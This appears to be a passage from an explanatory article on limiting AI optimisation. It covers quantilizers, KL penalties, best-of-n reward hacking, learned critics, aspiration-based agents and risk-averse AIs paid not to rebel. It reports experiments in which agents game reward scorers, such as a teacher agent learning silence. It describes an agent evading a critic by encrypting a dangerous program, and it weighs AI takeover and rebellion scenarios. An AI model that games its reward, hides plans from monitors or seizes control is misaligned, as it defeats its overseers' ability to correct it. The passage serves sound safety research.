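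Kwa and colleagues note that designers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by using a reward with a light tail or an upper limit. Such a reward prevents infinite average scores, but it doesn't make disasters rare. In the earlier calculation, scores ran only from 0 to 1, and the KL penalty still permitted a 6 per cent chance of disaster.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites the heavy-tail result as evidence that training with a KL penalty can still exploit errors in the reward. Huang and colleagues, who assume that rewards have an upper limit, cite a separate proof that a KL penalty can fall short of the best possible guarantee, whatever its weight.

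### Staying close to an imitator

All these calculations assume that the base model is the distribution the operators trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that if the base model is only a learned imitation of a trusted person, staying close to it doesn't keep an agent close to the person. For example, if the person would never press a certain button but the imitator presses it one time in 1,000, an agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator and infinite KL divergence from the person.

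The paper's main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every pattern of behaviour a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. The theorem concerns events that have never happened before.

1. For any program that predicts the person, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new event happens and then predicts near-maximal pursuit of the agent's reward.
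2. The event has never happened, so the two programs fit the past equally well.
3. If the addition takes D bits, the imitator gives the longer program at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the shorter one.
4. The agent can wait for the event and then maximise its reward, with a total divergence from the imitator of no more than about D bits.

This limit doesn't depend on how safe the person is or how much data the imitator has. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

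The same argument sets a lower bound on ε for a quantilizer that samples from such an imitator. If D is 40, the imitator gives the reward-maximising policy a probability of around one in a trillion after the event. A 0.001-quantilizer then chooses that policy about one time in a billion if the policy ranks highest. If D is 20, the quantilizer chooses it about one time in 1,000. An agent with a KL limit of 28 nats could choose the policy every time in both cases, so the quantilizer is much safer as long as q stays far above 2⁻ᴰ.

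The researchers considered limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence and found it worse. Even if the base model copies the person perfectly, an agent under a total variation limit raises the probability of only the actions it values most. A limit of 0.01 could permit a 1 per cent chance of an action the person would never take. A KL limit at least rules out any action whose base probability is exactly zero.

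They also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A second model rated the tone of the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward when the tone was more positive. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, which tended to produce an empty reply from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agents used much of their divergence allowance early to establish this pattern, and continuing it then added little divergence. Those with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing so that more replies would fit. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the original model better than the 10-nat agents 85 per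 cent of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 89 per cent of the time.

The researchers doubt that the teacher keeps answering with silence in as many as one in 22,000 real conversations. Yet 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000, was enough to move the model a long way towards this behaviour. This supports their claim that imitators give too much probability to simple behaviour that people rarely show.

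The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The researchers say it doesn't test whether the highest-scoring policies are generally simple, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. The selection was also very strong for a quantilizer, since 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000 and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million.

### How quality changes as n grows

As n increases, best-of-n sampling often improves true quality at first and then worsens it, because more samples mean more chances to find an output that the scorer overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind reward-based training, notes that the method is simple and needs no extra training, but warns that it can worsen the effects of a flawed reward model.

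Huang and colleagues calculate how much best-of-n can lose because of errors in its scorer. Suppose the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is m². In the worst case, all the error falls on a group of outputs with base probability 1/n. The mean squared error within that group is then nm², so a typical error there is m√n. Best-of-n can choose from this group most of the time, so its loss can be about m√n. If m is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss can be about 0.1 at n = 100 and about 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000.

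For a quantilizer, the same reasoning gives a bound of m/√q. This grows more slowly than Taylor's k/q as q falls, but it is loose for rare disasters because squaring the errors gives the largest ones most of the weight. Suppose an action with a base probability of one in a billion does a million points of harm and all other actions do none. Then k is 0.001 and m is about 32. At q = 0.1, Taylor's bound is 0.01 points and the m/√q bound is 100 points.

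Huang and colleagues measured the effect on mathematics and science questions. They drew 20,000 answers to each question and simulated best-of-n with n = 8,192, which corresponds to q of about 0.0001. The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, compared with its ordinary answers. The four scorers are reward models of increasing size.

| Questions | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma-RM (2 billion) | Llama-RM (3 billion) | Armo-RM (7 billion) |
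|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The same amount of selection was harmful with a poor scorer and very useful with a good one. With the weakest scorer, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as n increased. The researchers' χ² method avoided this fall and finished 0.9 per cent above the ordinary answers, but many of its other advantages over best-of-n were not statistically significant.

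*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains that, as n grows, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common among those the scorer rates highest. A scorer can give correct answers higher scores on average and still give its highest scores to wrong ones if its scores for wrong answers vary more.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. A quantilizer then gets the following results.

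| Share of answers kept (q) | Lowest score kept | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 62% |
| 0.16 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.045 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.012 | 4 | 6% |

The paper also gives a way to estimate, from the scores alone, when further sampling is likely to do harm. The method works best when the scores of correct and incorrect answers form two separate groups. Other cases need more study, according to the paper.

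According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, as n grows, the average true quality of best-of-n outputs either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This is too strong as written, because quality can change direction twice. Suppose the top 0.001 per cent of outputs by score are good, the rest of the top 0.1 per cent are bad, the rest of the top 10 per cent are good, and everything else is bad. Best-of-n then returns a good output about 10 per cent of the time at n = 1, 90 per cent at n = 100, 10 per cent at n = 10,000 and almost always at n = 1,000,000. The theorem's conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

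In Khalaf and colleagues' main experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Small reward models selected among the answers, and scores from a larger one, AlpacaRM, served as a proxy for true quality. With some of the small models, quality rose and then fell as n increased. With others that disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, it was best not to select at all.

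A separate test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the scorer's ranking only within the top 5 per cent. Once n reached about 50, a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring outputs gave average quality about 10 per cent higher than best-of-n. Setting that rule correctly required knowing the true quality of a sample of outputs.

### Why these tests can miss a disaster

The models in these studies are small by current standards. A more basic limitation is that the worst result the studies count is usually a wrong or unhelpful answer. An average over such results can be excellent while the risk of disaster rises. In the earlier example, s is one in 1,000, ε is one in a billion and extreme strategies score highest. Suppose a useful output is worth 1 point, a disaster is worth −1,000 and everything else is worth 0.

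| n | Chance of success | Chance of disaster | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in a million | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | About 0 |

A test with 800 prompts at n = 10,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including a disaster. If it includes none, the testers see almost perfect results and no reason to stop raising n. Even a set of ten million outputs, about as many as Khalaf and colleagues scored, has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing an output this rare.

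*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that control robots from images and written instructions. It separately records how often the robot completes its task safely and how often it violates a constraint. As n grows, selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high. At n = 75, the researchers tried the softer selection rule at four strengths, on 60 cases with ten repetitions each. No single strength was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, and they call the rule's benefit modest.

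This is closer to a test of safety, but 600 trials can reveal only fairly common failures. If a system had no violations in any of them, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that its true violation rate was below about one in 200.

Forecasts of rare failures from ordinary tests, like those of Jones and colleagues, don't always work. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), no such forecast can work if a model's risk scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. The paper therefore proposes training the model so that its rare failures are easier to forecast.

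## Proposals for removing the remaining extreme strategies

A quantilizer can still choose any extreme strategy that ranks in its top q fraction, however carefully operators choose q. Several proposals are meant to remove these strategies by changing which actions the agent draws from, which harms it guards against, or what it aims for.

### Discarding the top of the ranking

In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant asked why a quantilizer should keep the highest-scoring actions. It could instead draw from actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and would then never pick the plans most likely to exploit the proxy.

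Suppose the designers discard the top share t of the base distribution. The remaining slice has a total base probability of q − t, so the agent takes each action a in it with probability γ(a)/(q − t). This raises the limit on amplification from 1/q to 1/(q − t), or from 10 to about 11.1 when q = 0.1 and t = 0.01.

Among the ten trading plans, the crash plan makes up exactly the top 1 per cent, so discarding that 1 per cent removes it. If the crash scored only 55 points, between the mispriced bond (60) and the merger forecast (50), the cut would instead remove a quarter of the bond plan's probability and leave the crash in the slice.

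| | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Same, without the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Crash scores 100: chance of a crash | 10% | 0 |
| Crash scores 100: average score | 59.0 | 54.4 |
| Crash scores 55: chance of a crash | 10% | 11.1% |
| Crash scores 55: average score | 54.5 | 53.9 |

When trimming works, it eliminates the risk of disaster, which no choice of q can do. In the earlier case, s is one in a million, ε is one in 100 million, and the extreme strategies rank above all the useful ones. A quantilizer with q = s + ε then causes a disaster 1 per cent of the time. If the designers also discard the top one in 10 million, the agent succeeds every time and never causes a disaster. They don't need to know ε exactly, because this cut would still remove every extreme strategy if ε were ten times larger.

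This depends on the extreme strategies being at the very top. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It lists quantilizers and satisficers as forms of "limited optimization", designs based on the intuition that an agent needs more optimisation pressure to discover reward hacking than to discover the intended behaviour. But a plan can be disastrous without having the highest score. A trader who causes a small crash, or who bets only a little on a large one, might earn about as much as a very good honest trader. If extreme strategies are spread evenly through the slice, trimming doesn't change their share of it.

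Operators who know only k, the average hidden cost of the base distribution, have no reason to trim, because a plain quantilizer with q = 0.09 has the same limit of 11.1 as the trimmed one and a higher average score (60 points instead of 54.4). One reply to the 2023 question was that trimming the top can still be best, as it sometimes is for Gillen's agent, if the designers have reason to think the proxy gets worse there faster than Taylor's model assumes.

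The same participant asked why the agent should draw at random when it could always take the action at the 99th percentile. The reply was that always taking one action departs much further from the base distribution than drawing at random does, which is also why the agent that always exploits the mispriced bond has a worse guarantee than a quantilizer.

The reply accepted that an agent could calculate the best percentile, and take that action every time, if it knew how true value and error were distributed. But the calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions. Suppose that half of all answers to a question are correct, and that scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25 for wrong ones. The best choice is an answer that scores about 2.8, which is correct 75 per cent of the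 time. Operators who think the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.1 will instead choose an answer that scores about 5.8. They will expect it to be correct 92 per cent of the time, but it will be correct only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

Another reply accepted trimming for single decisions where most of the danger comes from actions around the 99.99th percentile and a 99th-percentile action is good enough. That covers tasks like stacking blocks but not curing cancer, where operators want the agent to do something people would hardly ever do, so they can't restrict it to what people are likely to do. If only one plan in a million is useful, discarding the top 1 per cent removes all the useful plans along with the harmful ones. The designers would have to make a far finer cut, in a part of the ranking where they have almost no experience of which plans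 are safe.

### Cutting by score and providing a safe plan

The rule that picks among all actions within a set percentage of the best score has the opposite weakness, since a harmful plan with an enormous score can be the only one that qualifies. The rule's inventor therefore preferred to use it with a capped proxy and a safe plan known to score well, as in the paperclip example.

A cap alone doesn't give safe and extreme plans equal rank, because the agent still compares their expected scores. Suppose one plan in 100 simply makes the paperclip, with a 99 per cent chance of success, and one plan in a million takes over a factory to make sure, with a 99.9999 per cent chance. The table shows how often each agent takes over the factory.

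| Agent | Chance of taking over the factory |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.00001 | 1 in 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Picks among plans within 5% of the best score | 1 in 10,000 |
| Picks among plans within 0.5% of the best score | Certain |

The 5 per cent rule lets designers find a good slice without knowing s, and leaves a risk of about ε/s. But they do need to know how reliable the safe plan is. If that plan worked only 90 per cent of the time, the rule would exclude it too and keep only the takeover.

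The reward threshold in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* is a similar cutoff. It works well there because no reward can exceed 1, so a corrupt state can't raise the threshold that uncorrupted states have to meet.

### Guarding only against harms a model can learn

A comment on Taylor's 2015 forum post pointed out that when q is small, drawing and scoring about 1/q actions takes too long, and that there was no obvious way to train a model to quantilize directly. Taylor's guarantee covers every possible cost function, and nobody can train an agent against all of them.

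The commenter suggested guarding only against cost functions that a model can compute efficiently and learn. The designers would train an agent to score well, together with a critic that looks for a cost function under which the agent does much worse than the base distribution.

A reply described a version in which the critic makes bets. The odds could work as follows.

1. In each round, the designers draw one action from the agent and one from the base distribution, without telling the critic which is which.
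2. The critic can stake up to one point on each action.
3. For each point staked, it wins q points if the action came from the agent and loses one point if it came from the base distribution.
4. The designers train the critic to make a profit and the agent to score well without letting it.

A bet on an action is profitable on average only if the agent takes that action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. At q = 0.1, an agent that always exploits the mispriced bond gives the critic an average profit of 0.1 − 0.04, or 0.06 points a round. A quantilizer exploits the bond 40 per cent of the time, so the critic's average profit is zero.

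Designers can train a learned critic with standard methods, but it could also make the agent less cautious about unlikely harms. Taylor's adversary can assign all the hidden harm to one exact angle of a robot's joint. A learned critic would probably treat nearby angles alike, so the robot could keep to a narrow range of good angles without being penalised as if one of them were disastrous.

The drawback is that the 1/q limit now holds only for groups of actions that the critic can recognise. In Taylor's share-trading example, an agent encodes a dangerous program in its pattern of purchases and sales. If it encrypted the program first and the second computer had the key, the trades would look random to any critic that couldn't break the encryption. The critic would then find no profitable bet, however much more likely the program had become.

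Rare actions are also hard for the critic to learn to bet on. Suppose an agent picks an extreme strategy one time in 10,000 and people pick it one time in a billion. The amplification factor is 100,000, far above the limit of 10 for q = 0.1. But a critic that always bet correctly on this strategy would earn about 0.00001 points a round and see the strategy about once in 10,000 rounds. Training could easily end before the critic learned to bet on it, leaving the agent with the kind of fault a quantilizer is supposed to prevent.

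*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a guarantee with a similar restriction for a different design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. Once it has received high rewards for a long time, it has a lot to lose from trying anything new. If familiar behaviour earns 0.9 and a new scheme would earn 1 if it worked, then with L = 999 the agent tries the scheme only if it thinks the chance of getting −999 instead is below one in 10,000. When the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

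Ebtekar and Cohen guarantee that if a short computer program can detect an event, the agent's own policy never triggers it before a mentor has. For these events, the guarantee is stronger than a limit on amplification, because the agent can't cause a new kind of disaster even once. But it doesn't limit how often the agent repeats something a mentor has done, or cover harms too complicated for a short program to detect. A quantilizer that draws from the mentors' behaviour limits both, though the limit becomes weak at small q.

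### Aiming for a target

An agent that doesn't prefer higher scores has less reason to choose plans with extreme ones. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that receives a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, and must keep its expected result within it. The result can be a single number, such as profit.

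1. Using a model of its environment, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after each possible action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method the designers like, including at random.
3. If that action would take the expected total out of the target range, the agent also picks an action that errs in the other direction.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the expected total back into the range.
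5. After each step, it works out a new target for the rest of the task.

With a target of 20 to 30 points, a trading agent could toss a coin to choose between the merger forecast and holding cash, for an expected score of 25. It could get the same expected score by triggering the crash a quarter of the time and holding cash otherwise.

The target limits how often the agent chooses the crash but doesn't exclude it. If no plan can score below zero, an agent with an expected total of at most 30 can take a 100-point plan at most 30 per cent of the time. That is worse than the quantilizer's 10 per cent at q = 0.1. If the crash scored a million points, the limit would fall to 30 in a million, while the quantilizer would still choose it one time in ten. An aspiration therefore protects best against plans that score far above the target. The limit doesn't restrict a disastrous plan that scores 25,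 and it disappears if the agent can offset a huge gain with a huge loss.

Dima and colleagues use additional safety criteria to choose among acceptable actions. One criterion favours states from which the agent couldn't make the future very unpredictable even if it tried, and another favours behaviour close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against strictly minimising any of these measures, since that would be another form of optimisation. They prefer a random choice weighted towards safer actions, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

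That reason depends on how the random choice works. Choosing evenly among acceptable actions doesn't use a trusted base distribution, so it favours whichever idea has the most variants, as in the random choice among 100 buttons. Drawing from human behaviour would help, but the paper measures closeness to the default policy by KL divergence, and a policy that is close by this measure can still make a rare disaster much more likely than a quantilizer would.

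The method can also limit risk directly, because an aspiration can cover several quantities at once, including the probabilities of events. Operators could ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing the task and at most a one in 10,000 chance of a market crash. The algorithm guarantees both if they are possible together and the agent's model of the environment is correct. With a quantilizer, operators try to limit such risks indirectly by choosing q. Unlike a quantilizer's limit, however, these guarantees cover only disasters that operators have listed and that the model can predict.

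### Making agents averse to risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, in case they have goals of their own and might rebel to achieve them. Each additional unit of a resource would be worth less to such an AI than the last, so it would prefer a certain $40 to a coin toss for $100. Humans could then pay it small amounts to cooperate, and it would risk losing the payment if it rebelled.

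One proposal is to give the AI the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is its wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility can never exceed 1, so when α is 0.01, even control of the universe has only slightly more utility than a few hundred dollars.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Comparing the expected utilities of rebelling and accepting the offer gives the payment needed to dissuade it from rebelling.

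1. Rebellion is worth at most 0.50.
2. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)).
3. The two are equal when e^(−0.01x) = 1/51, so x is 100 × ln(51), or about $393.

Forethought puts the necessary offer at about $394, or a wage of around 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want nearly the whole universe. But if α were much larger, the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger but less certain payment.

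No payment will deter an AI that thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive. The authors accept that this could happen with extremely powerful AIs and propose making deals with weaker ones first. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that risk-averse AIs would give no warning, since they would rebel only once they were almost sure to win. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide much the same warning without the damage.

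A quantilizer handles a promising but disastrous plan differently. Suppose honest trading gives an agent a 60 per cent chance of $500, while causing a market crash would bring it a vast fortune if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With α at 0.01, honest trading has an expected utility of just under 0.6. The agent never attempts the crash if the chance of success is 50 per cent, and always does if it is 65 per cent. If one trader in a million would attempt the crash, a 0.1-quantilizer would attempt it at most one time in 100,000 in either case.

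Risk aversion therefore protects against gambles, including ones that no human has tried, but not against plans that are sure to succeed. It also doesn't prevent harm to others when the agent's own resources are not at risk. A quantilizer protects against plans that are rare among humans, however likely they are to succeed. The two methods could be combined in a quantilizer that ranks plans by risk-averse utility. Long shots would move down the ranking, and the 1/q limit would still apply to the near-certain plans left at the top.

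When a reader asked about Taylor's paper in the same newsletter discussion, the respondent said quantilizers were similar in spirit. The respondent added that this type of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, however, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The point about training is fair for small q, where sampling takes too much compute, because nobody has shown how to train a general-purpose agent that reliably keeps within the 1/q limit by itself.

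Developers can train risk aversion only on small gambles, but the decision that matters is whether the AI attempts a takeover. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to avoid risk at low stakes and tested it at astronomically high ones. According to Forethought, the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly.

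In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a different method on four models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had been given the description. They then changed the format of the test questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". On the four of these tests that check for risk aversion, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the right option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well or better.

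The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested the exact degree of risk aversion, and all four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Thornley is an author of both studies. In the main tests, models say what they would choose in imagined situations, which is weak evidence of what they would do with a real opportunity to seize power.
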